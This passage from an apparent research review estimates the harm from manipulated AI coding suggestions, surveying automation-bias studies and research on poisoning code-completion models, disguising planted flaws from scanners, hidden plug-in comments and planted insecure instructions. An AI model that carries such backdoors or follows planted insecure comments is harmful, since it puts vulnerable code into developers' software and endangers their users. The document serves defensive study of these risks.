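The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists changed their judgements even more. The 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. With wrong suggestions, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very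 experienced ones. The radiologists chose a category on a standard scale, so some wrong suggestions may have been plausible alternatives.

Automated advice also misleads clinicians outside such experiments. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had misread as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary drug treatment.

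Errors were common in these experiments, appearing in three of six cases in the Pakistan study and 12 of 40 in the mammography study. An attacker can make manipulated suggestions much rarer, which gives people fewer reasons to become suspicious. The experimenters also did not optimise their errors to escape notice, whereas an attacker could test many versions of a suggestion and keep the one that people or scanners miss most often. People could therefore accept a well-designed manipulated suggestion more often than they accepted the errors in these experiments.

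In Chanda and colleagues' data, physicians abandoned their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when they thought at least one cited source supported the model's wrong answer, but in only 2 of 25 when they saw no such support. This suggests that presentation could matter a lot, although the comparison was not randomised, and physicians who found an answer convincing may have read its sources more generously. Still, an attacker who controls an answer can usually choose what it cites.

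Developers can run code, which should make ordinary mistakes easier to reject than a wrong diagnosis, but this should not help with a flaw in code that still works, such as the joined database query. A biased sentence in an email or essay often has no correct answer to compare it with, so counting reversals does not work there.

### What makes people check

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested several explanations for why people check AI suggestions poorly, in an experiment with 2,784 online workers. The workers looked at tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure "according to the AI", and decided whether the figure was correct. The researchers had prepared every figure themselves, without an AI. The workers saw each suggestion before forming their own view, as developers usually do.

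**Effort.** Half of the workers had to type in the right value whenever they rejected a figure. They rejected fewer figures, both wrong and right, than workers who didn't have to type anything, so their overall accuracy was about the same (68% against 66%). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites this experiment as evidence that people correct AI less when correction takes extra effort. The effect could be larger in programming, where a developer who rejects a function may have to write it from scratch rather than type one number.

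**Difficulty of checking.** Workers in Beck and colleagues' experiment caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or emissions category. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counted as a valid figure, even though those rules were at the bottom of every screen. SQL injection is more like these errors, because spotting it also depends on knowing a rule. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, also reports that people defer more to AI when its output is harder to verify.

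**Time pressure.** Theory predicts that people in a hurry will rely more on automation, but some earlier experiments found more reliance and others less. Rosbach and colleagues gave their experts ten seconds for half of the images. Harmful reversals were equally common with and without the limit, at 19 out of 280 in each condition. In those cases, the experts' estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points under time pressure and 19 without it. Experts under time pressure also moved further towards the AI's predictions in general. However, a countdown does not reproduce a heavy workload well, and 19 cases per condition are too few to settle the matter.

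**Expertise.** Experience usually helps but does not eliminate the problem. More experienced pathologists relied less on the AI, as did more experienced radiologists in the mammography study. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four that did not all had experts doing tasks from their own field, while five of the nine used workers from an online platform, who had little stake in the task. This would make results from students and crowdworkers a poor guide to how professional developers behave, though developers with programming experience may not have security experience.

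Knowledge of AI may have a less straightforward effect. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) used the aircraft task in a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice, people with a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those with the most background. Kahn and colleagues drew their comparison group for the cadets from this sample.

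**Attitude to AI.** In Beck and colleagues' experiment, workers' attitude to AI was the strongest predictor of performance. Those who had expressed a favourable view of AI in the survey missed more wrong figures, and sceptics were more accurate. Kahn and colleagues, by contrast, found that neither beliefs about AI nor background in it predicted who would follow wrong advice.

**Accountability and pay.** In an experiment by Mosier and colleagues, making pilots accountable for their performance did not significantly affect it. Pilots who felt accountable, whether or not the experiment had made them so, checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may simply have been more careful people. Beck and colleagues offered some workers a bonus for finishing in the top 10% for accuracy, but this did not improve accuracy. The bonus was only £0.75, so a larger one might work.

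**A run of correct advice.** Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions but had no comparison group without them, so the study did not measure their effect. Beck and colleagues showed some workers three correct figures first and others three wrong ones, and found no meaningful difference in how the two groups handled the next seven. Three examples may be too few to change an opinion of AI that people already hold. A longer record probably matters more, since Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which people made more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A poisoned assistant that behaves normally until a trigger appears would resemble the consistently accurate aid.

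### Rejecting correct advice

People also reject advice they should have taken. When someone prefers their own judgement despite evidence that an algorithm would do better, researchers call it algorithm aversion. This limits attacks because a person who distrusts a tool is harder to steer through it. In the Pakistani trial, about 30% of the physicians did not consult ChatGPT at all, so planted errors could not reach them through it.

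In a study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians kept a wrong answer in 61 of the 171 cases (36%) where the model had offered the right one. They switched to correct advice much more often than to wrong advice, so they were using some judgement about which answers to believe. That judgement protected them from some of the model's errors, but not reliably.

Kahn and colleagues report that cadets and the public both rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds. That figure is probably too high, because it seems to include rounds in which people kept a correct first answer after the AI agreed with it. If the cadets did as well as they had in practice and half of the advice was correct, only about one round in nine would have combined a wrong first answer with correct advice.

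Beck and colleagues cite research in which people became more averse to an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it still outperformed humans. An attacker could therefore drive users away by making an assistant visibly worse, but changing only a few suggestions would do little damage to the tool's reputation.

### When relying on the tool is reasonable

A person can accept wrong advice without being biased. Suppose that an assistant is right on 95% of yes-or-no questions, a person is right on 80%, and their errors are independent (these numbers are invented). They would disagree on 23% of questions, and the assistant would be right in 19 of every 23 disagreements. The person would do best to follow the assistant unless they had a specific reason to doubt its answer, but they would then also accept any manipulated suggestion that gave them no such reason.

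Alberdi and colleagues (2009) argue that terms like "over-reliance" can misrepresent why people make errors with computer support. If designers assume that users are careless, they may introduce training or procedures that don't address the real cause. In the invented example, the person drew a sensible conclusion from the assistant's record. The record is misleading only because an attacker chose when the assistant would be wrong, and the person can't see this from the suggestion itself.

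## Tests on models and editors without human participants

Researchers can test an attack on an assistant without asking anyone to use it. They give the model unfinished code, collect its completions and run a vulnerability detector over them. They usually report a vulnerable-output rate, the share of completions that the detector flags as insecure. This rate helps estimate the chance that the assistant shows a manipulated suggestion (*m* in the formula for added harm), but it does not measure whether anyone would accept the suggestion.

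The attacks tested in this way either poison the model's training data or change only what the model reads at inference time, for example through context injection. Poisoning takes more preparation than an inference-time attack but can affect everyone who uses the model. In an inference-time attack, the attacker has to get the misleading text into each victim's editor or files.

### How poisoning attacks developed

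In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) trained two code completion models, one using GPT-2 and the other a design named Pythia, on 2,800 popular Python projects. They then tried to make the models recommend insecure settings. One was ECB, an encryption mode that reveals patterns in a message because it encrypts identical blocks of text identically. Programmers already choose ECB by mistake, so a suggestion to use it looks plausible.

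Schuster and colleagues chose a trigger that the victim would type anyway, the line that selects the encryption mode. They added at least 800 altered files to the training data. The GPT-2 model, which had never made ECB its top suggestion, then did so in every test file, and its accuracy on other code did not fall. Pythia was harder to poison. ECB never became its top suggestion, but an obsolete version of the protocol that secures web connections did in about 40% of files.

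The paper also introduced attacks that target a particular project or company. Files from the same project or company often share a distinctive line, such as a copyright notice or the name of a core module. The attacker can plant examples in which the insecure setting follows that line and the secure setting appears everywhere else. This worked well with model poisoning, where the attacker trains the finished model directly, for instance by controlling the plug-in that delivers it. ECB became the GPT-2 model's top suggestion in 73.6% of files from the targeted projects and 0.3% of other files. With data poisoning, where the attacker can only contribute files, the figures were 49.5% and 22.0%. A 22.0% rate outside the target undermines the purpose of targeting, since many other developers would see the insecure suggestion and could report it.

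The planted files contained the insecure code in plain view, so anyone who knew what to look for could easily find them. In *TrojanPuzzle*, Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023) identified every poisoned file of this kind with a single rule in Semgrep, a static analyser. A company could run such a rule over its training data and delete whatever it flags. Aghakhani and colleagues therefore moved the insecure code into docstrings, the descriptive text inside Python functions. Static analysers generally ignore docstrings, but models learn from them.

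A defender could still search all text, including docstrings, for the dangerous phrase. The attack that *TrojanPuzzle* is named after leaves the most suspicious word of that phrase out of the planted files. Other words take its place, and from many such examples the model learns to copy the missing word from elsewhere in the file. The model then makes the insecure suggestion only if the victim's code contains that word in the right kind of place. For one of the flaws tested, more than 98% of the relevant files contained the word in such a place.

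Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. When openly insecure files made up 0.2% of the fine-tuning data, a small model produced at least one insecure completion in ten tries for 41.88% of relevant prompts. The docstring version, which hid the code from static analysis, was almost as effective, at 41.25%. Leaving out the suspicious word as well reduced the figure to 20.42%.

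A developer usually sees one suggestion, not ten, so these percentages don't measure how often a developer would see an insecure one. If 41.88% of prompts produce at least one insecure completion in ten, the share of all completions that are insecure could be anywhere from about 4% to 42%. The results for 50 tries show that the poisoning worked much better on some prompts than on others. If every prompt had the same chance of an insecure completion, about 5% per try, 50 tries would have produced at least one for 93% of prompts, but the actual figure was 56.88%. Developers who happened to write the susceptible kind of code would therefore see the flaw fairly often.

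In both versions, the planted files look clean, but the finished suggestion contains the ordinary insecure line, which a scanner in the developer's editor can flag. *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack, CodeBreaker, meant to solve this. The attacker uses GPT-4 to rewrite insecure code, keeping the flaw, until static analysers no longer flag it. The disguised code goes into the training data as normal code, so the attack also works when a company strips out comments before training. The model later suggests the flaw in its disguised form.

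Yan and colleagues report that GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, used as vulnerability detectors, also missed the disguised flaws, although both could catch the flaws from the earlier attacks. Language models have become much better at finding vulnerabilities since 2024, so the same disguises might fail today, but an attacker could also use a newer model to create new disguises.

Disguising a flaw mainly affects *s*, the survival of an accepted flaw, by helping it pass later scans. The effect on acceptance is harder to predict. A developer might find even a light disguise odd and reject the suggestion, or might miss the flaw because it no longer looks like a textbook example. Yan and colleagues looked for rewrites that changed the code as little as possible, since heavily altered code attracts attention.

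### How feasible is poisoning?

Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) argue in *Poison with Style* that earlier poisoning attacks were impractical because they relied on the attacker getting a trigger into the developer's prompt. This is a fair objection to triggers that are fixed, arbitrary phrases, but it applies less well to the attack by Schuster and colleagues, who chose triggers that programmers type anyway.

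Tran and colleagues used the layout of the code as the trigger. Many teams run an automatic formatter that gives every file the same spacing and line breaks, and of the 100 leading Python projects the researchers examined, 68 enforce a style on contributions. Their attacker publishes a poisoned model on a model-sharing site as a secure coding assistant, which avoids having to contaminate another company's training data. However, the attack only works if developers choose that model over well-known alternatives, and the paper assumes that some will.

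Tran and colleagues could not poison the model using existing collections of vulnerable code, which were too low in quality and too varied to train on, and a single round of fine-tuning barely changed the model's behaviour. They succeeded by first teaching the model to recognise formatting styles from more than 100,000 real code samples, then training it on between about 13,600 and 32,700 constructed examples for each weakness.

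The table shows the vulnerable-output rates for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, the main poisoned model. The middle columns cover real files chosen because their task gives the model an opportunity to introduce the flaw.

| Planted weakness | Constructed files, with trigger | Suitable real files, with trigger | Suitable real files, without trigger | Random real files, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
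| Improper input validation | 94.9% | 90.9% | 5.8% | 46.8% |
| Path traversal (access to files outside the intended folder) | 87.6% | 64.8% | 5.4% | 29.8% |
| Command injection | 93.0% | 80.9% | 3.6% | 30.8% |
| Cross-site scripting (running a script in another user's browser) | 94.1% | 95.2% | 9.5% | 83.2% |
| SQL injection | 67.2% | 35.3% | 1.1% | 1.0% |

The paper's headline figure of 95% comes from the constructed files, which resemble the training examples. Rates on real code vary much more, and SQL injection almost disappears in random files, probably because few of them query a database. The rate for cross-site scripting was 83.2%, but the unpoisoned model produced that flaw in none of the same files. The poisoned model may therefore have been adding web code where the task did not call for it, which a developer could find strange.

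Poisoning also made the model somewhat worse at programming. The original model solved 85.4% of HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems, while the poisoned versions solved between 73.8% and 82.9%. The version that suggested SQL injection had the largest loss. A developer who compared models before choosing one might notice the largest of these losses, but probably not the smallest. Asking the poisoned model for code without the weakness barely changed how often the weakness appeared.

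Greater size does not seem to protect a model from poisoning. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reports research in which the largest models were the most susceptible and common defences could not remove the planted behaviour. The code experiments described here all used models that the researchers could train themselves, and none poisoned the training run of a commercial assistant. The results therefore do not show how much planted material would survive a commercial assistant's much larger datasets and later safety training.

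### Changing what the model reads

Some assistants look up example code in a collection and add it to the prompt. *CodePoisonRAG* (2026) describes an attack that plants a vulnerable example in this collection. The planted example does the same task as a legitimate one and keeps its function names and documentation, so the search still finds it. Its comments may describe the code as secure. The attack resembles data poisoning but requires no retraining, and the planted example affects the model only when it is in the prompt.

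*Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on LLM-Based Code Completion* (Jenko, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) presents INSEC, an attack in which someone who controls an editor plug-in uses it to add a short comment to every request sent to the completion service. The plug-in inserts the comment just above the point where the model will write, and the user never sees it. To find an effective comment, a program tries many variants and keeps the ones that produce vulnerable completions most often. Most of the resulting comments mix words, code fragments and unusual symbols, and make little sense to a human reader. The search needs no access to the model's internals, and for GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct it cost at most $5.80 per weakness.

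Jenko and colleagues judged the attack by two measures:

- **Vulnerable-output rate** = insecure completions ÷ all completions, on tasks that can be solved either securely or insecurely.
- **Preserved correctness** = share of completions that pass functional tests under attack ÷ share that pass without the attack, on ordinary programming tasks.

If 80% of completions work normally and 72% work under attack, preserved correctness is 90%. An attacker needs both preserved correctness and the vulnerable-output rate to be high. A tool that always proposed insecure code that rarely worked would have a perfect vulnerable-output rate, but users would reject its suggestions and soon stop using it. The attacker would have raised *m* but lowered *a*, the chance that the developer accepts.

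Across 16 CWEs in five programming languages, INSEC raised the share of vulnerable outputs by around 50 percentage points, and by up to 60 for some models. Correctness always fell by less than 22% in relative terms, and it barely fell for GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct and GitHub Copilot. More capable models generally kept more of their correctness, perhaps because they are better at ignoring an irrelevant comment when the task has nothing to do with security.

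GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct produced vulnerable code in 22% of completions without the attack and 73% with a comment optimised for that model. Comments optimised for two other models raised the rate to 55% and 59%, so an attacker can prepare the attack on a model they run themselves and then use it against a commercial service. When Jenko and colleagues combined the comments for all 16 weaknesses, the rate of vulnerable output was still almost double the normal rate.

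The measures come from different tasks, so high scores on both don't show that the insecure completions work. Each weakness also had only four tasks in the final test, although the researchers sampled 100 completions for each. The detector, CodeQL, probably caused little error, because a manual check found it 98% accurate on these tasks.

A malicious plug-in can run commands with the user's privileges, so an attacker could use it to steal the user's files directly. Bad suggestions give the attacker a further advantage, because a flaw that the developer accepts can remain in the code even after they uninstall the plug-in. Once the company releases the software, the attacker can exploit the flaw on the company's servers.

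### Instructions hidden in comments

A comment planted in shared code has to look normal to readers, which rules out the strange text that INSEC tends to produce. Munir and colleagues tested plainly worded insecure instructions on ten open models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. They wrote 700 small, unfinished Python web applications, each with a comment stating an insecure objective, covering ten types of weakness. Depending on the model, 77.4% to 92.3% of completions contained a weakness of at least medium severity, compared with 1.7% to 5.1% on 700 ordinary coding tasks without insecure instructions.

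The comparison overstates the effect of the comments because the attack tasks differed from the ordinary ones. In every attack task, input from a user reached a sensitive operation such as a database query. Most of the ordinary tasks had little room for a vulnerability. Munir and colleagues acknowledge that a fairer test would keep the same unfinished program and change only the comment.

The wording of the request also limits what the experiment shows. It asked the model to complete the parts of the code marked by the comments, and so told it to do what each comment described. In a real attack, the developer might ask for something else while the planted comment sits in an imported file, and the model might then ignore the comment. The experiment shows that these models rarely resist an insecure instruction when the request directs them to it, but it does not measure how often they would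 follow one that the developer had not pointed them to.

The detector can also inflate such results, because some of its rules match the patterns requested in the comments. Without those rules, the rate under attack fell to about 62–79% for eight models and 46–54% for the other two. Any weakness of medium severity or above counted as a success, even if it was not the one requested, so an attacker who needs a particular flaw would succeed less often.

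A model's size, age and specialisation in code made no clear difference. Models without instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, were also susceptible, averaging 86.5% compared with 84.5% for models with it. In all three cases where a model was available in both forms, the tuned version was slightly less susceptible. However, 13 billion parameters is small by current standards, and the study did not include the models behind commercial assistants, which have had more safety training.

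Munir and colleagues also tested whether automatic screening of the output would catch the flaws. The table gives the share of vulnerable completions that each screen missed. The lower figures use reference labels based partly on the screen's own results, and the higher figures use labels that exclude those results.

| Screen | Vulnerable completions missed |
|---|---|
| Bandit, a static analyser for Python | 79% |
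| Taint analysis, which follows user input through the code | 68–69% |
| A language model acting as judge | 29–32% |
| All three together | 22–26% |

The best single screen missed about a third of the vulnerable completions, and adding the other two helped only a little. The language model was Phi-3, a small model from 2024, so a current one could do much better. But no human decided which completions were really vulnerable, and the table omits flaws that every detector missed, so the true share missed could be higher.

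Del Orbe, Hastings and Vaidyan (2026), in *Context-Based Adversarial Attacks on AI Code Generators*, tested subtler wording in 2,800 trials on CodeT5+, CodeLlama, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. They split the trials for each type of weakness equally between neutral prompts and three kinds of misleading context. On average, 3.5% of outputs were vulnerable with neutral prompts and 37.4% with misleading context. Direct insecure instructions succeeded in 55.0% of trials, insecure example code in 31.4%, and hints that security didn't matter, such as a comment calling the code a quick prototype, in 17.5%. GPT-4 followed direct instructions in 80% of trials, but hints and examples in 10% each.

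This study partly answers the objection about different tasks, since its neutral and misleading prompts covered the same weaknesses. It also suggests that an attacker has to trade effectiveness against subtlety, because a direct instruction works best but is the easiest for a human reader to recognise. The exact numbers are uncertain, because GPT-4's rate under attack is 40.0% in one of the paper's tables, while the rates for the three techniques in another average 33%. All four models are also several generations old.

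Del Orbe and colleagues found that misleading text succeeded in 62.1% of trials when it was just before the function, but in only 22.7% when it was at least 300 tokens (words or parts of words) away. Munir and colleagues, however, got vulnerable code wherever in the file they put the comment. This may be because they asked the model to complete every marked part, so it had to find the marks. If so, Del Orbe and colleagues' result is probably closer to what happens when a misleading comment is only background.

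### Next edit suggestions

Editors that propose the next change collect more context than ordinary completion tools, and collect it more often. Lyu and colleagues found that eight kinds of action can prompt a new suggestion, including moving the cursor, selecting text and undoing an edit. Besides the code and edit history, the editor can send the model an outline of the file and any current error messages.

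Lyu and colleagues derived 12 risk vectors from this design, which are ways a security problem could enter the code or stay there. They tested each on Zeta, the open model used in the Zed editor, by reconstructing the prompts the editor would have sent. They then tested a sample of the scenarios by hand in Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Trae and Zed. The table gives the share of cases in which the problem appeared.

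| Risk vector | Problem tested | Zeta | Four editors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own training | Weak encryption, with nothing in the context to suggest it | 90% | 57.5% |
| Recently viewed code | A secret from a file the developer had only looked at | 70% | 77.5% |
| Edit history | An unsafe query style copied from earlier edits | 33% | 55% |
| Undone edits | A deleted password suggested again | 100% | 90% |
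| Surrounding code | Direct use of an unsafe function found in a nearby helper | 80% | 100% |
| Other files | An insecure shortcut from test code | 100% | 100% |
| Logging | Sensitive data written to a log | 82% | 87.5% |
| Visibility changes | An internal function opened to the web | 90% | 85% |
| Component replacement | Missing security settings after a change of library | 46.4% | 62.5% |
| Jumps to a new location | Other instances of the same flaw skipped | 90% | 52.5% |
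| No further suggestion | A security fix left incomplete | 43% | 82.5% |
| A series of edits | An insecure query after several sound suggestions | 69% | 85% |

The overall figures are 74.44% for Zeta and 77.92% for the four editors. Zeta's figure is the average of its 12 rates, with each vector weighted equally. Component replacement accounts for 3,000 of the 4,100 trials and has a low rate, so weighting by trials would reduce Zeta's figure to about 55%. Lyu and colleagues designed every scenario to provoke a particular failure, so neither average measures how often ordinary suggestions are insecure.

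The rates for individual vectors are also less precise than they look. Except for component replacement, each of Zeta's rates comes from ten scenarios repeated ten times, and each editor was tested once on ten scenarios. Zed runs Zeta, but its results often differed from those of the reconstructed prompts. Zed copied unsafe queries from the edit history in none of its ten cases, compared with 33% in the reconstruction, and left the security fix incomplete in all ten, compared with 43%. The rates evidently depend heavily on details such as when the editor requests a suggestion.

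The four editors chose weak encryption less often than Zeta did, probably because most of them use stronger models. That advantage disappeared when the context already contained insecure material. Across the five vectors that test this, the problem appeared in an average of about 85% of cases in the editors and 77% with Zeta. A better model may write safer code from scratch and still copy an insecure pattern it finds in the project. However, the paper gives no rates for the same tasks with clean context, so it is unclear how much of the problem the context caused.

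These tests involved no outside attacker. The insecure patterns and secrets came from the same codebase, and Lyu and colleagues describe a set-up in which developers contaminate the context through routine work. The results therefore concern ordinary mistakes, but they are relevant to attacks because an outsider could try to use the same paths, for example by contributing a file that the developer later opens. The tests don't establish whether that would work as often, since the attacker would have to get the file into the project and have the developer view it at a useful moment.

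To test a series of edits, Lyu and colleagues simulated someone writing database queries and checked whether the model eventually proposed an unsafe one. Zeta did so in 69% of cases. They write that after several correct suggestions, an insecure one "is accepted in 69.00% of cases", and treat this as evidence of complacency. But no developer took part, so the figure can't be used as a value for *a*. Similarly, the 43% for incomplete fixes is the share of cases in which the model stopped too early. The experiment didn't test whether developers would take the lack of further suggestions to mean that the work was finished.

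### What developers report

Lyu and colleagues did ask people about their habits in the survey mentioned earlier. They reached 385 people through a multinational IT company and a university, and kept the 269 who passed an attention check. About a third of them worked mainly in security, a much larger share than one would expect among programmers in general.

Of the respondents, 81.1% said they had noticed insecure next edit suggestions, and 62.4% had seen the editor propose test data, such as a key written directly into the code, for use in production. Only 28.6% said they always review suggestions thoroughly, while 32.0% said they skim or rarely examine them. More than half (55.0%) accept suggestions because the code looks clean, and 37.9% accept some without review to avoid typing something long or complex. An attacker can easily make a manipulated suggestion look clean, and has more room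 to hide a flaw in a longer one.

The finding that only 12.3% explicitly check security may slightly exaggerate the problem. Checking function, checking security and relying on tests appear to be alternative answers, so a developer who first checks that the code works and then thinks about security could be counted only under function. The 81.1% figure may understate the problem, because people can report only the insecure suggestions they recognised, and nobody knows how many they missed. Respondents who had never noticed a leak of sensitive data were disproportionately junior, which could mean that junior developers encountered fewer leaks or overlooked more of them.

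### From a vulnerable-output rate to *m*

In all of these attack experiments, the researchers had already put the attack in place. They had poisoned the model, installed the plug-in or written the misleading comment into the prompt. The chance *m* that a real developer sees a manipulated suggestion at a given opportunity is smaller:

***m* = *r* × *v***

Here *r* is the chance that the attack reaches the developer's assistant at that moment, and *v* is the chance that the assistant then makes the manipulated suggestion. The experiments estimate *v*. For a poisoned model, *r* depends on how many developers install it and how often the trigger occurs. For a planted comment, *r* depends on how often the editor includes the file containing the comment in the context.

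In one example, Del Orbe and colleagues suppose that 5% of the documentation an assistant reads contains misleading text. With their rates of vulnerable output, 37.4% for misleading context and 3.5% for neutral context, the overall rate rises from 3.5% to 5.2%. The 5% is an assumption, and the true share could be far lower. But an attacker who targets one company may not care about the average, because *r* can be close to 1 for the few developers who work on the file the attacker has altered.

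A vulnerable-output rate also includes flaws that the assistant would have suggested without the attack. INSEC accounts for only about 51 percentage points of GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct's 73% rate. Munir and colleagues' results don't show how much their attack added, because their baseline comes from easier tasks.

Several of the papers treat a bad suggestion as nearly equivalent to a successful attack. Aghakhani and colleagues assume that the victim will trust the model's suggestions "with little vetting", and Munir and colleagues assume that no security review by the developer catches the flaw. These assumptions set *a*, *s* or both close to 1. If an assistant suggested manipulated code at 85% of opportunities, and developers accepted it at the 35% rate at which physicians in Chanda and colleagues' experiment gave up correct answers, the code would be accepted at about 30% of opportunities,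 before any later testing or review. Only experiments in which developers make the choice can show whether 35% is close to the right figure for code.

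## Experiments with developers using ordinary assistants

Developers accept insecure suggestions even when nobody has tampered with the assistant. Experiments on ordinary use can't give a value for *a*, the chance of accepting a planted flaw, but they show which habits an attacker could rely on. They also help set the baseline for estimating added harm.

### Early experiments with Codex and Copilot

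The best-known number in this field comes from a test without developers. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2022), Pearce and colleagues had GitHub Copilot generate 1,689 programs for tasks related to MITRE's list of the most dangerous weaknesses. Without any attack, about 40% of the programs were vulnerable. The researchers chose tasks that left room for a flaw, so the rate may not hold for the code Copilot wrote for its users. The study also didn't test how many of the programs a developer would have accepted, or whether people would have done better. Klemmer, Horstmann and colleagues (2024), in *Using AI Assistants in Software Development*, cite a 2023 replication in which the share had fallen from 36.54% to 27.25%.

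Experiments with people began soon afterwards. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) gave 47 people, mostly students, five short programming tasks. Of these, 33 chosen at random could query an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, and copy its answers into their code. The other 14 worked without it, and everyone could search the web. The table shows how many answers were fully secure and how often participants copied the assistant's output.

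| Task | Secure answers, with AI | Secure answers, without AI | AI outputs copied, no security experience | AI outputs copied, security experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypting text (Python) | 21% | 43% | 22.4% | 9.2% |
| Signing a message (Python) | 3% | 21% | 15.0% | 16.7% |
| Restricting access to one folder (Python) | 12% | 29% | 5.0% | 4.7% |
| Adding a record to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% | 25.3% | 6.7% |
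| Formatting a number (C) | 21% | 14% | 0% | 0% |

The group with AI did worse on four of the five tasks. The odds of a secure answer were about half as high with the assistant across all tasks, after adjusting for background. The p-value was 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the effect is likely but not firmly established.

The paper gives inconsistent results for the database task, which invites the joined query. Its text reports that 36% of the AI group and 7% of the control group left their code open to SQL injection, a significant difference. Its results table, however, puts 21% of the control group in the insecure category. The control group had only 14 people, so 7% is one person and 21% is three. With three, the difference between the groups would no longer be close to significant.

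On every task, people in the AI group also rated their answers as more secure, on average, than the control group rated theirs. Within the AI group, people who wrote insecure answers trusted the assistant more than those who wrote secure ones did. On the folder task, for example, their trust ratings averaged 4.0 and 1.5, respectively. Trust may have led people to accept bad code, or people who knew more about security may have written better answers and seen more faults in the assistant's.

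Sandoval and colleagues got a milder result in *Lost at C* (2023). They asked 58 students to program a shopping list in C, some with a Codex assistant. The students with AI produced security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than the others, according to the summary in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026).

These results conflict less than they seem to. Writing a shopping list in C mostly tests how a program handles memory, while most tasks in the other experiment required knowing a security rule, such as which encryption mode is safe. The only C task in that experiment also showed no clear harm from AI. The assistant often answered that task in the wrong language, and participants never copied its output directly, so it had little chance to affect security. Sandoval and colleagues also used a weaker Codex model with fixed settings,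 and they counted bugs, whereas Perry and colleagues classified whole answers as secure or insecure. A third experiment, by Asare and colleagues, also used C. Jost and colleagues report that people wrote more secure solutions to the harder of its two problems with Copilot, and did about equally well on the easier one with or without it.

### Does asking for security help?

Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026) report a more recent pair of experiments in *The AI tool can’t make it any worse*. They asked 21 computer science students and 80 freelance developers to finish a website's registration feature, which has to store users' passwords. A safe program stores only a salted hash, made by mixing the password with a random value and scrambling the result, so that a thief who copies the database can't easily recover the passwords. They randomly assigned participants to one of four conditions: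 no extra instruction, an instruction to use an AI tool, an instruction to store the passwords securely, or both.

The researchers scored each program from 0 to 7 for security. Freelancers whose programs stored passwords in plain text were then asked to make the storage secure, and most of them sent a new version.

| Instruction to freelancers (20 in each group) | Submitted plain text at first | Mean score, first version | Mean score, final version |
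|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 1.3 | 5.2 |
| Use AI | 17 | 0.3 | 3.4 |
| Store passwords securely | 3 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Both | 6 | 3.3 | 3.9 |

The security instruction made a large difference, whether or not participants were also told to use AI. Most people could evidently store passwords reasonably well when asked, with whatever help they found. They overestimated how likely they were to do so unasked. Of the 40 freelancers who received the security instruction from the start, 31 said they would have stored the passwords securely anyway, but only six of the 40 who did not receive it hashed the passwords in their first version.

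Yardim and colleagues also report that AI use strengthened the effect of the security instruction. In the group with both instructions, the 13 people who used AI scored significantly higher than the seven who didn't, with means of 4.6 and 0.9 when calculated from the individual results. But those seven had ignored the instruction to use AI, and all but one of them had also submitted plain text, so they may have read the task carelessly. In the group with only the security instruction, who could choose whether to use AI, the gap was much smaller, at 4.2 for users and 3.7 for the rest. The randomised comparison points slightly the other way, since people told to use AI had lower average scores whether or not they also had the security instruction, though neither difference was significant. Together, the results suggest that AI did not weaken the effect of the security instruction much, but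 they don't establish that AI strengthened it.

The students' screen recordings show how they came to drop secure advice. One student asked ChatGPT about checking passwords, and it recommended bcrypt, a sound hashing method, along with several suggestions for making the feature work. The student adopted everything except bcrypt. Two others asked how to hash passwords and got code that used bcrypt, but they didn't want to add an external library or couldn't get it to load. They asked for a version without one, and ChatGPT gave them a weaker method. In these cases, the students gave up secure hashing but kept the code that made their programs work. The same habit helps an attacker who manipulates suggestions, because the flaw is part of the code that makes the program work.

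Jost and colleagues tested Google's Gemini with 159 developers, most of whom worked as freelancers or in industry. The developers built part of a small web application in Python with the free version of Gemini, the paid version or no AI. The researchers told everyone to pay attention to security. They then checked the 138 working programs for five types of flaw.

| Flaw | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
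|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Cross-site scripting | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Improper input validation | 83% | 90% | 78% |
| Cross-site request forgery (another site triggers actions in a logged-in user's account) | 96% | 93% | 96% |

Programs written without AI avoided an average of 1.8 of the five flaws, compared with 2.1 for those written with the free version of Gemini and 2.3 for those written with the paid version. These differences were not statistically significant, but the researchers had planned the sample to detect a medium-sized effect, so a small benefit remains possible. The lower rate of insecure password storage suggests that Gemini may have helped with some flaws and not others. General programming experience was associated with better security, but security experience was not.

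Developers in all three groups were overconfident. The average program contained about three of the five flaws, yet the developers rated its security between 5.2 and 5.5 out of 7. The ratings were almost the same with and without AI, so the assistant doesn't seem to have been the main cause of the overconfidence in this experiment, unlike in the one with Codex.

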